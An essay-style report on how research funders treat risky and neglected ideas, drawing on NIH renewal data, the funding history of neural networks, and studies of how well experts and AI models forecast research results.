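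Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that the difference in success rates was slight and might partly reflect the difficulty of judging proposals that span two panels' fields. She also said that the ERC had removed feasibility from the first step of its evaluation because it worked against high-risk projects. Ayoubi and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in a Swiss programme meant for breakthrough research, where scientists inclined towards novel work were more likely to apply but less likely to win.

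### Risky projects

A research project is novel if it differs from earlier work, and risky if its success is uncertain. Azoulay and Greenblatt illustrate the distinction with Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's 1984 claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly straightforward to test, which shows that a contrarian project can carry little technical risk.

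Reviewers also respond differently to novelty and risk. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about highly novel proposals than about others. But when Gallo and Schmaling (2022) showed mock reviews to 605 experienced reviewers, their scores varied more for projects described as riskier. Choosing proposals by a rule other than the average score might therefore help risky proposals more than novel ones.

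Discussion among reviewers can hurt a proposal that divides them. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Evaluators were shown scores randomly set higher or lower than their own and could then revise. They lowered their scores more after seeing critical ones than they raised them after seeing favourable ones. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 9 and 3 out of 10, then see each other's scores. If the enthusiast comes down two points and the critic goes up one, the average falls from 6 to 5.5, although neither has learned anything new about the project. Carpenter and colleagues (2015) found that discussion in real panels moved about one in ten applications across a likely funding line, more often downwards.

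The largest study of risk itself, by Azoulay and Greenblatt, covers 103,164 funding cycles of NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can compete to renew these grants when they end, and 45% of the cycles led to a renewal. The researchers measured risk in four ways, all based on the papers a grant had produced, and compared the riskiest and safest tenths on each measure.

| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal rate, riskiest versus safest decile | Renewal rate, riskiest decile versus the middle |
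|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap in citations between the grant's best and worst papers | 9.5 points lower | 4.4 points lower |
| Disruption | A paper that later work cites without citing its sources | 11.1 points lower | 2.2 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics new to that scientist | 6.9 points lower | 2.8 points lower |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that no other grant winner in the same panel and year proposed | 4.0 points lower | 1.3 points lower |

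The gaps range from 9.5% to 24.4% of the renewal rate in the middle deciles. But more than half of each gap comes from the safest grants being renewed unusually often, so a risky grant is at much less of a disadvantage against an ordinary one. The gap is smallest for standing out, the closest of the four measures to contrarian research.

Azoulay and Greenblatt call their estimates a lower bound because everyone in the sample had already won a grant. If reviewers also turn down risky proposals at the first application, the riskiest work never entered the data. The sample also leaves out grants that produced no papers and ideas that scientists never sent to NIH because they expected a rejection. The estimates are a lower bound if these gaps reflect how reviewers respond to risk, which the study cannot establish.

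The study is observational. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see the renewal proposals, the scores or who had applied for renewal. They assumed that a project's first round of papers showed how risky its next round would be. Their revised abstract defines risk as a choice made in advance, but extreme outcomes and disruption become visible only afterwards. Bold work and poor work can also look alike on such measures. A grant that produced one celebrated paper and one uncited paper counts as risky, but a panel may decline to renew it because of the weak paper. The gaps persisted after the researchers controlled for the scientist's record, institution, panel and year, though some narrowed when they also controlled for the number and quality of the grant's papers. A further check suggested that unmeasured factors would have to matter more than the measured ones to explain the results away. The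 researchers still describe their findings as associations, not causal effects.

In the same data, more novel grants were renewed more often, by about as much as riskier grants were renewed less often. This seems to contradict the medical school experiment, perhaps because the two studies measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations of topics that had never appeared in print, while Azoulay and Greenblatt counted combinations that had first appeared within the previous three years, which would include fashionable subjects. Fashion may not be the whole explanation, because Azoulay and Greenblatt's result held when they shortened the period to one year. The medical school's evaluators also rewarded modest novelty. Most likely, reviewers want new work but become wary of proposals very unlike anything they know.

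### Whether the penalty is too large

Some caution is reasonable, not least because a public agency has to account for its failures. Showing that panels are too cautious requires evidence that society would gain if they funded more risky work.

Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that funders should tolerate the most risk where they know least about a project's potential value, because they learn the most from trying something there. They found something closer to the opposite, with a larger penalty for new investigators and a smaller one for members of the National Academy of Sciences on most measures. The penalties for pivoting and standing out were also larger in more novel research, but those on the other two measures were not clearly larger.

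The result on new investigators has another possible explanation. A panel that knows little about a scientist should give more weight to the latest grant. Uneven results would then hurt a newcomer more than a famous scientist, even if the panel did not mind risk.

Patents cited riskier renewed grants at a higher rate, which supports the charge of excessive caution more directly. But for extreme outcomes the relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for how productive the first grant had been. An earlier comparison found more hits and more flops among scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute than among NIH grantees, but that doesn't show that NIH panels punish risk. Excessive caution is plausible, but it has the least support of the three complaints about peer review.

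Funding staff can be cautious too. Wagner and Alexander (2013) studied a US National Science Foundation programme for high-risk research in which staff chose projects without outside review. According to Veugelers and colleagues, the staff routinely spent only a small part of the money available. Removing the panel is therefore not enough if the people who replace it also fear failure.

A penalty can also discourage scientists from proposing unusual work. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) uses a theoretical model to explain why scientists so often propose safe research when reviewers must judge proposals before results exist. Among early-career scientists who were rejected at the ERC's final stage, highly novel papers became less common over the next five years. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these scientists had learned that novelty is not rewarded.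 In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, 78% said they would change their research significantly if grant agencies did not constrain them. A contrarian funder who looks only at other funders' rejected applications will miss ideas that scientists never submitted.

Even if reviewers were strongly biased against novelty, a typical rejected proposal would not be good. Suppose that ten of 100 very novel proposals are excellent, and that a biased panel funds only seven of the 100, two of them excellent. The 93 rejected proposals include eight excellent ones, or just under 9%. A funder who picked at random from the rejected proposals would do slightly worse than one who picked at random from all 100, because even this panel chose better than chance. To benefit from the panel's mistakes, the funder needs a way to tell the eight excellent proposals from the other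 85.

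## Who paid for neural network research, and what that precedent shows

Artificial neural networks are the best-known example of research that most experts dismissed and that later succeeded on an enormous scale. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. It learns a task from examples by adjusting those strengths until its outputs are right, so nobody has to write rules for the task. Nearly all leading AI systems now work this way. But for decades the networks did only moderately well at tasks such as recognising images and speech, and most researchers considered them mildly interesting at best, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025).

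Much of the money for neural network research came through ordinary channels. The field also had more funders than the few brave backers whom advocates of contrarian funding often credit with keeping it alive.

### How the field lost its main funder

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a neural network that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Only one layer of its connections could learn. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed that such networks cannot perform some simple tasks, and questioned whether neural networks would ever be useful for intelligent computation. Most AI researchers came to prefer symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols using explicit rules.

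The loss of interest mattered more because one funder dominated the field. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) cites an estimate that DARPA, the US military's research agency, supplied about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. DARPA's own 1988 study says the agency had "largely abandoned" neural networks after Minsky and Papert's criticism.

The sociologist Olazaran argues that evidence alone did not settle the controversy, since researchers can always interpret the same results in different ways. That may be true, but the mathematical criticism of single-layer networks was correct, and in 1969 nobody had a widely accepted way to train networks with more layers. The sceptics were wrong to extend their judgement of single-layer networks to those with more layers.

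Some related work continued under other names. Bernard Widrow, who had built early neural networks at Stanford, spent the 1970s and early 1980s on adaptive filters, which learn to clean up signals. In 1986 he went to a neural network meeting in Snowbird, Utah, where a speaker mentioned Widrow's 1963 work. Nobody there recognised him, so he had to raise his hand and introduce himself.

### Psychology grants in San Diego

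The revival began largely in psychology. In 2024 the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for federally funded research with unexpected benefits, went to three of the people responsible: David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton. In the late 1970s the National Science Foundation (NSF) had given Rumelhart and McClelland a grant each to study how people perceive letters. People recognise a letter faster in a word than in a random string, which is hard to explain if the mind must identify every letter before it considers the word. They built a network of letter and word units that influenced one another, and its results were similar to those of human subjects.

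Around the same time, Don Norman, a senior scientist at the University of California, San Diego, got money from the Sloan Foundation to bring together young researchers from several disciplines. One of them was Hinton, who had left academia after a doctorate in AI. The university first rejected his application, then offered him a place in 1978. He returned for six months in 1982 to plan a book with Rumelhart and McClelland, and they formed the Parallel Distributed Processing group. The Office of Naval Research and a private foundation also supported the group. Judging by its dates and interests, the foundation was probably the System Development Foundation.

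In 1986 the group published its two-volume book, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation. This method compares a network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each connection contributed to the error. It changes every connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Other researchers had already developed similar methods, but the San Diego group showed that backpropagation could train the multi-layer networks that Rosenblatt had been unable to train.

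These grants were not bets on AI. "I was never thinking about building an AI," McClelland says in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), which adds that the NSF and the Navy did not anticipate the outcome either. At the time, the NSF had only to judge a modest, testable proposal to explain some data on perception. The approach was unorthodox in psychology too, but a reviewer could approve of it without believing that neural networks had any future in computing. The NSF relies on peer review, which critics blame for rejecting unusual ideas, yet the NSF helped to pay for this one.

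### The System Development Foundation

According to an account quoted in *The Believers* (2015), a Slashdot discussion, a man named Smith telephoned Hinton one night in the 1980s and offered to support long-range speculative research. Smith said he was particularly interested in work that would fail or take a long time to succeed. Hinton won $350,000.

The quotation and the $350,000 figure both come from a February 2015 profile in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, published roughly three decades after the call. The profile tells the history mainly through Hinton's career, so both probably come from his memory. At least one detail is wrong. Smith supposedly said he worked for the System Development Corporation, but a Slashdot commenter who knew him pointed out that his employer was the System Development Foundation. The grant itself is plausible, but the amount is less certain.

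Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*, a guide to the foundation's archive, explains where the money came from. The corporation began as a nonprofit that wrote software for the US Air Force. It became a for-profit company in 1969, and the foundation received most of the shares on condition that it eventually spend the proceeds on research. After three failed attempts to take the corporation public, the foundation sold its controlling stake to Burroughs, a computer company, in December 1980. Charles Smith started as the foundation's director of programmes in 1981. The guide's short index of names includes Francis Crick, who attended the San Diego group's meetings, but not Hinton, so it does not establish the size of Hinton's grant.

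The foundation's trustees did try to fill gaps left by other funders. They held seminars to find out who was already paying for what and favoured important projects that seemed unlikely to get money elsewhere. Their eight fields included neuroscience and unconventional computer designs. Smith sought out researchers, visited laboratories and sometimes helped applicants rewrite a proposal for the NSF or the Department of Defense.

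However, the foundation was more cautious than the telephone call suggests. It sent promising proposals to outside experts for confidential review. In their first year the trustees insisted on seeing every document, but there was too much material and it was too technical, so from the end of 1982 they relied on the reviewers' recommendations. Smith and the trustees decided which work was neglected, and the reviewers advised on its quality, an arrangement that is easier to copy than one person's hunches.

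The foundation also planned to spend everything within a limited time, because the trustees thought this would have more effect than small grants over a longer period. By 1984 it had committed half its resources and stopped encouraging new proposals. When it closed in June 1988, it gave about $7 million to the RAND Corporation, the research organisation the original company had come from, to complete the remaining grants.

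### DARPA's second attempt

By 1988 neural networks were no longer neglected. Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. About 160 people attended the 1986 meeting in Snowbird, and 2,200 attended a conference two years later.

In October 1987, DARPA began a study of neural networks, directed by Widrow. The study led to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million, though Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year, compared with the proposed $49 million a year. A trade journalist linked this caution to the $500 million DARPA had already spent on AI over the previous decade.

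Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, called the programme a gamble. He said DARPA hoped large networks would do much better on large problems than small networks had done on small ones. He admitted that the theory was not good enough to support this hope, so DARPA would have to test it by experiment. The programme also paid for work on theory and hardware, and compared neural networks with rival methods on problems such as recognising continuous speech.

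According to Swarthmore College's *Military Funding*, DARPA's stated aim was a system with the intelligence of a bee within five years. The programme failed to meet that aim. Backpropagation worked on small problems but was not widely adopted in AI, because computers were too slow and datasets too small. "We thought it would solve everything," Hinton recalls in the Golden Goose Award's account. Even Hinton misjudged which approach in his own field would succeed. In 1985 he dropped out of editing the group's book because he thought the future lay in Boltzmann machines, a different kind of network, and he now calls that a big mistake.

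Fields's hope about large networks wasn't proved right until 2012. A funder reviewing the programme in 1995 would have had little reason to expect that it would be.

### Canada's support

Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (now called CIFAR) offered him a fellowship, as he later told the institute. CIFAR is a nonprofit that uses public and private money to support networks of researchers at different universities. Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), an ordinary government funder, also paid for Hinton's work. University of Toronto slides credit both with funding the basic research from 1987 to 2017 that was behind the AI boom. NSERC has traditionally spread modest grants over a large share of its applicants, which makes it easier for an unfashionable researcher to keep going.

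CIFAR's first AI programme, which began in 1983, was not specifically a bet on neural networks. *It's only impossible until it's not*, CIFAR's fortieth-anniversary timeline, credits the programme with advances in computer vision and knowledge representation, a core subject of symbolic AI. Funders who write their own histories tend to give later successes a prominent place near the beginning. The timeline puts Hinton in the first group of researchers in 1983, but he joined in 1987, according to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*.

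The more contrarian decision came in 2004, when Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it for ten years. Mel Silverman, who recommended programmes to CIFAR, was a physician and did not share most computer scientists' doubts about neural networks. He liked the group's ambition and persistence, and noticed how attentively the others listened to Hinton.

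Some popular accounts put the budget at about $10 million over ten years, and others at 10 million Canadian dollars a year, roughly ten times as much. Industry Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013) makes the smaller figure more plausible. A federal grant of $25 million supplied about a third of CIFAR's revenue over the five years from 2007–08 to 2011–12, so its total revenue was about $75 million, or $15 million a year. A budget of $10 million a year would have taken two-thirds of that revenue.

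The government did not tie its grant to particular programmes, so the amount for neural networks can only be estimated. In a later evaluation, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017) counted 14 CIFAR programmes and found that about 15% of funding went on costs outside them. If similar figures applied earlier, each programme received an average of $15 million × 0.85 / 14, or about $0.9 million a year, which fits the smaller figure well. Even in 2016–21, CIFAR's budget for all its core activities was only about $21 million a year, according to the department's *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR*.

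This money mostly helped researchers work together. CIFAR arranged two or three meetings a year for each programme and gave members relatively small sums for research. It did not run laboratories, and it left salaries to the researchers' universities. In 2005 the neural network programme held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 participants. Under the rules described in 2017, CIFAR gave programmes at least five years before a formal review, though this one came up for renewal after four. CIFAR's page for the programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, records renewals in 2008, four years before the result that made the field famous, and in 2014.

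The 2017 evaluation warns that outcomes are hard to attribute to CIFAR because most of the projects had other funders. The sums in the table below therefore understate the cost of the research. University salaries may well have been the largest contribution.

| Payer | Period | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Late 1970s | Not reported | Models of letter perception |
| Sloan Foundation | Late 1970s | Not reported | Bringing young researchers to San Diego |
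| Office of Naval Research | Late 1970s and 1980s | Not reported | Models of human cognition |
| System Development Foundation | 1980s | $350,000 to Hinton, from a later account | Long-range research |
| NSERC | From 1987 | Not reported | Hinton's research in Toronto |
| DARPA | From 1989 | $33 million approved, $390 million proposed | Comparisons with other methods, theory and hardware |
| CIFAR | From 2004 | About C$1 million a year (estimate) | Meetings, training and small research sums |

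### What the 2012 breakthrough needed

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to classify photographs. Their network misclassified about 15% of the images, compared with about 25% for rival systems. They trained it with backpropagation, as Hinton might have done in 1986, but two things had changed since then.

One was data from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had assembled from the internet. The contest supplied more than a million labelled examples. CIFAR had helped on a smaller scale with a dataset of 60,000 small colour images that bears its name. It appeared in 2009 and became a standard test for the field.

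The other was computing power. The team used two graphics cards designed for video games. Together they could perform at most about 3 trillion calculations a second, roughly a thousand times as many as the Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of 1988. A thousand of those machines would have cost several times the $2 billion or so that Widrow wanted to request. So even if DARPA had accepted the most ambitious plan in 1988, it still would not have produced the 2012 result. Demand for better video games did more to solve this problem than any research funder did.

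Companies also paid for some of the research itself. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. LeCun's design, the convolutional network, was the basis of the 2012 system. By then speech researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM had also found that deep networks, which have many layers, were significantly more accurate than the method that had dominated for 30 years. Members of CIFAR's programme had developed those networks, but the companies had the data and the products to use them in.

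Every team in the contest had the same photographs, and anyone could buy the graphics cards. Hinton's group won because it also knew how to make large neural networks work, and few people had worked on the subject long enough to learn how. Long-term support from CIFAR, NSERC and the universities had helped to preserve that knowledge.

But groups outside Toronto were also making progress. In 2011 a team at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, won a contest in recognising traffic signs with convolutional networks trained on graphics cards. With several groups at work and computers improving every year, the breakthrough would probably have come within a few years even without CIFAR's programme. The programme therefore brought the technology forward, perhaps by a year or two, and trained some of the people who developed it. That is still a very large effect for about $1 million a year. It is less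 clear whether the effect was good, and Hinton himself now spends much of his time warning about the dangers of AI.

### Bold programmes that disappointed

A fair test of the precedent has to include programmes that failed. Japan's Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982, was the most famous AI programme of its time. Over about ten years, the government spent roughly $400 million on computers that would use many processors at once to reason by formal logic. The engineers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so fast that there was little demand for specialised ones. As the project neared its end, Olazaran noted that Japan expected to include neural networks in its successor.

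DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was partly a response to the Japanese project. From 1983 to 1993 the agency spent about $1 billion on computer hardware and AI, with military goals that included a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. The programme produced useful work in areas such as speech recognition and parallel computing, but not the general machine intelligence DARPA had promised. The Swarthmore page criticises the programme for pursuing specific military applications before doing the necessary general research. The early NSF grants emphasised general research instead.

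Both programmes show that research with large budgets and bold goals can fail. They are imperfect comparisons for a contrarian funder, though, because they relied mainly on symbolic AI, which was then the dominant approach, and were far from neglected.

A closer match is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules by hand. Cyc had a determined leader, a small group of believers and decades of support, while most of the field lost interest in its approach. It has found some commercial uses but has not come close to its original aim. If it had succeeded, its backers would now be famous for their foresight. In 2000, an outsider would have struggled to say whether Cyc or neural networks deserved more patience.

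### From one success to a general rule

A funder needs to know how likely a neglected research programme is to become a great success. The history of neural networks makes it easy to confuse this with the probability that a great success was once neglected.

Suppose there are 1,000 neglected research programmes and 100 popular ones, and that 1% of the neglected programmes and 5% of the popular ones become great successes. That makes ten neglected successes and five popular ones, so two-thirds of the programmes in a history of great successes would once have been neglected. But a popular programme was five times as likely to succeed, and 990 of the neglected ones did not become great successes.

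A single famous case is also weak evidence of the success rate. Among 1,000 independent neglected programmes, the chance of at least one great success is more than 99.9% if the success rate is 1%, and still 63% if it is only 0.1%. People would therefore probably have a success story like that of neural networks at either rate, but a large portfolio of contrarian bets might be justified at 1% and a waste of money at 0.1%.

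This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that did well enough to attract attention. It affects the sources as well as the argument. The Golden Goose Award celebrates surprising successes, and CIFAR has an interest in promoting its most famous programme. Even a complete list of what CIFAR funded would leave out the proposals it declined. Its first open call for ideas, in 2014, attracted nearly 300 initial proposals and led to four programmes, and nobody knows what the other proposals would have achieved with the same support.

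CIFAR also ends programmes, which it calls a normal way to free resources for new ones. When CIFAR (2025) announced the closure of its quantum information science programme after more than 20 years, it praised the work warmly, which makes it hard to tell whether the programme had succeeded or disappointed. The official 2017 evaluation makes success similarly hard to judge, because its examples of "transformative social or technical innovation" include both the deep networks that were taking over speech recognition and a new definition of Québec's approach to cultural diversity.

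Even one surviving case shows that expert consensus can be wrong for decades, so a field's rejection of a research programme isn't necessarily final. It doesn't show how often such rejections are mistaken.

The second is that modest, steady support can keep a line of research going. For neural networks this was cheap, because a few researchers with university posts needed only meetings, students and small grants to continue. At $1 million a year, 25 years of support would cost $25 million. If success would be worth $2.5 billion more than what would have happened anyway, the funder would break even with a 1% chance of success. Only the added value counts, because a programme that brings a discovery forward by two years is not responsible for everything that follows from it.

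The history also suggests that timing affects how much money a neglected field can use. In 1988, an extra $300 million could not have bought the computing power that neural networks needed. After 2012, technology companies were willing to pay for almost everything. A philanthropist's money mattered most between those dates, when the field had few experts and little funding. During such a period, however, a funder cannot easily tell an idea that needs better tools from one that is wrong. Neural networks also had two advantages that other neglected subjects, including many in AI alignment, may lack. An unrelated industry was already building the hardware they needed, and a public contest made their success obvious.

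## Judging a neglected research programme before results arrive

A funder has to judge a neglected research programme's chances before the decisive results exist. Some features make success more likely, but each has also appeared in programmes that failed. Experts are also often poor at predicting how research will turn out.

### Pursuing a theory without believing it

Philosophers of science call one version of this difficulty the problem of innovation. A new theory has had little testing, so it usually has less evidence behind it than the established one. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could gather the evidence it needed. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) explains the philosopher Larry Laudan's 1977 answer, which is that scientists decide separately whether to accept a theory and whether to pursue it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it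 were true, while pursuing it means working on it. A scientist can reasonably pursue a theory that is less credible than its rivals, or even two theories that contradict each other.

In the early 1980s, most research favoured the view that acid causes stomach ulcers, so doctors had good reason not to accept Marshall and Warren's theory that bacteria cause them. But there was good reason to pursue the theory, because it suggested experiments worth doing. Researchers can also have good reason to accept a result but little reason to pursue it further. Fischer gives the example of the mathematician David Hilbert, whose work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, solved a long-standing problem and ended that line of research.

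*Rationally warranted promise* (2025) adds that judging an idea worth pursuing does not confirm it. This suits a hits-based funder, who can support a theory while thinking it has only a 2% chance of being right. A sceptic may agree with that estimate and disagree only about whether such a chance is worth the money.

According to *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025), Laudan's standard for pursuit can justify work on theories with serious conceptual or empirical problems if they might solve problems no other theory can. But many bad theories offer the same hope, so while the argument shows that funding a theory most experts reject can be reasonable, it doesn't show which one to fund.

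The philosopher Jamie Shaw argues that when research has no practical deadline, funders may as well treat all proposals as equally promising, because review scores can help predict success within five years but not beyond. Fischer replies that basic research does have deadlines, since a field that waits too long may lose the people who know how to do the work. That is a good reason to choose promptly, but it doesn't make the choice easier, and Fischer agrees that success in basic research is harder to predict.

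### Six signals

Each signal below appeared in a programme that succeeded and in one that did not.

| Signal | Success | Dead end |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for the neglect other than being wrong | Continental drift: before 1945, geologists had no detailed surveys of the ocean floor | Cold fusion (nuclear fusion near room temperature): supporters say that stigma keeps scientists away |
| An intermediate result that could have failed | John Dalton's atomic theory: it predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, and chemists found them | Torcetrapib, a heart drug: it raised "good" cholesterol as intended, but more patients died |
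| Improvement with more resources | Gravitational waves: the LIGO detectors picked up their first signal in 2015, after an expensive upgrade | Passenger airships: they grew larger and flew further until aeroplanes overtook them |
| Objections answered or turned into tests | Ulcer bacteria: Marshall swallowed some and developed an inflamed stomach | Polywater, a supposed new form of water: researchers tested for impurities and found them |
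| Able people who join at a cost to themselves | Messenger RNA, the basis of some COVID-19 vaccines: Katalin Karikó accepted a demotion and kept working on it | Cold fusion: the Nobel laureate Julian Schwinger left the American Physical Society after its journal rejected his paper |
| Use of the results by outsiders | Neural networks: Bell Laboratories used them to read postcodes | Cyc: companies found some commercial uses for it |

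An explanation for the neglect is the easiest signal to produce, because almost everyone with a rejected theory has one. Some of these explanations are true. Progress may be slow only because few people are working on a problem. NIH renewals also suggest that reviewers penalise risk, although Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, cautions that nobody has validated those measures of risk against outside data. An explanation is more convincing if it implies what would happen if the obstacle were removed. Stigma, for example, was probably not what had held back cold fusion, because a team that Google had funded for several years reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the phenomenon.

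An intermediate result counts for more if it could easily have failed and if it bears directly on the final goal. The cholesterol results for the drug torcetrapib met the first condition but not the second, because raising good cholesterol in this way did not protect patients. It also matters who sets the threshold for passing. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI models proposed small experiments and set a threshold for each in advance. In four runs, the models proposed to test the same claim about prediction errors. In three of them, the models set the threshold at a difference of five percentage points, and the results passed. In the fourth, they set it at eight points and the result failed, although the AI reviewers read all four results as support for the claim.

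Azoulay suspects that requiring preliminary data discourages bold projects. In one proposed test, randomly chosen NIH grantees would be told to leave such data out of their renewal applications.

Laudan held that scientists may always pursue whichever programme is solving problems fastest, even if a rival has solved more in total. Dalton's theory qualified, although its rival had a century of support. Fischer objects that a new programme has no record to measure and that past progress may not continue. The rate of progress also depends on the period chosen. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, but their record over the past century is excellent. A funder can learn more from the related question of how much performance improved with each increase in money, data or equipment, and whether those gains are shrinking.

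Researchers' willingness to test objections is a better guide to how soon a funder will find out whether their theory is true than to whether it is true. The philosopher Will Fleisher calls such considerations "inquisitive reasons", which are reasons to investigate a theory but not evidence for it. Polywater caused great excitement in the late 1960s, but by 1973 its leading advocate had conceded that impurities explained the results. A funder can lose much less money on a false theory if its researchers are honest than if its supporters find a new excuse for every failure.

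People who give up money or status for a theory show that they are sincere, but they can still be wrong. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found that more confident forecasters of social science results were less accurate. Recruits to a research programme are better evidence for it if they reached their views separately, since ten former students of one professor may all be repeating the professor's opinion.

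Outsiders have less reason to fool themselves, because they can drop a tool that does not work. But a tool can be useful even if the larger theory behind it is wrong. For example, a company could profit from Cyc's database without bringing Cyc any closer to common sense.

### Combining the signals with a base rate

How much a signal should change a funder's estimate of a programme's chances depends on how rare success is. Suppose that 4 of 200 neglected programmes succeed, a base rate of 2%, and that a signal appears in 75% of successes and 20% of failures. It will appear in three successes and about 39 of the 196 failures. A programme with the signal has about a 3 in 42 (7%) chance of success, compared with about 0.6% for a programme without it.

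The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of success start at 4 to 196, or 1 to 49. The signal is 75/20 = 3.75 times as common among successes as among failures, a ratio statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 3.75 to 49, which is again a probability of about 7%.

Raising the estimated chance of success from 2% to 7% can change a funding decision, because a success then needs to be worth only about 14 times as much as a safe grant of the same size, instead of 50 times.

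These percentages are only illustrations. If 40% of failures had the signal instead of 20%, the chance would be under 4%. Survivorship bias makes the real percentages hard to find, because histories of great successes leave out the failures. To estimate them, a funder would need a list of programmes chosen without regard to outcome, and scorers who used documents from the time and didn't know how each programme ended.

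Multiplying the odds by 3.75 for every signal a programme shows is valid only if the signals are independent among successes and also among failures, and they rarely are. Multiplying anyway would give a 22% chance of success for two signals, 52% for three and 98% for all six, and nobody should be that sure of a neglected programme. One striking demonstration can attract able recruits and also persuade outsiders to try the method. In the case of cold fusion, the hostility of other physicists gave supporters an explanation for the neglect and also made support risky, so a single cause produced two signals.

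The correct multiplier for a second signal comes from comparing successes and failures that already have the first. Suppose that, among programmes with a good intermediate result, able people join 90% of the eventual successes and 60% of the failures. The second multiplier is then 90/60 = 1.5, which raises the chance of success from 7% to about 10%, well short of 22%. If able people always join after a good result, the multiplier is 1 and their arrival is no further evidence of success.

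Theoretical arguments can overlap in the same way. Supersymmetry, a theory in particle physics, proposes a partner for every known type of particle. It would explain why the standard theory seems to violate naturalness, roughly the principle that a theory should not depend on improbably exact numbers. Supporters saw this fit as a further reason to pursue supersymmetry. Critics answered that naturalness had weak foundations and that experiments kept failing to confirm supersymmetry, so the two merely supported each other. Fischer concludes that coherence alone cannot settle such a dispute.

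### How well anyone predicts research results

The average of many people's forecasts predicts the results of ordinary social science experiments fairly well. *Predicting Experimental Results* compared experts' forecasts with the effects of 18 treatments in an online experiment, in which nearly 10,000 people worked at a simple task. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. DellaVigna and Vivalt studied 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again accurate, though it overestimated the effects. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts on 469 effects from 70 survey experiments, and it also overestimated their size.

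The evidence is mixed on whom a funder should ask. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field did not improve forecasting accuracy, although some people did well across many studies. But an earlier project covered by UCLA Anderson Review found that social scientists who had published on the specific topic made better forecasts, as did teams drawn from several disciplines. Neither confidence nor general reputation is a good guide, so a funder should keep a record of each adviser's past forecasts.

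Predicting which AI research idea will work seems harder. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had 25 experts judge 45 pairs of ideas from published papers, with five experts per pair. The majority vote picked the better idea 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss. An individual expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which shows little consensus, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

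Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs, a lead of only seven pairs. On a larger set of 1,585 pairs, for which there was no human comparison, it reached 77%. Models without this training did no better than chance. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that their small trained model picked the winner in 77% of 869 test pairs, compared with 61% for GPT-5.

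Experts also struggle to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or an AI model. Before the work, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards the averages were 3.4 and 4.0, too small a difference to be conclusive with so few projects. On most criteria, an idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

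Experts sometimes know when they can predict a result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions for 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts were right about 20% of the time and AI models 14–26%. But experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy hardly changed with their own predictability ratings. A funder should therefore ask advisers whether the outcome is predictable, as well as what they expect.

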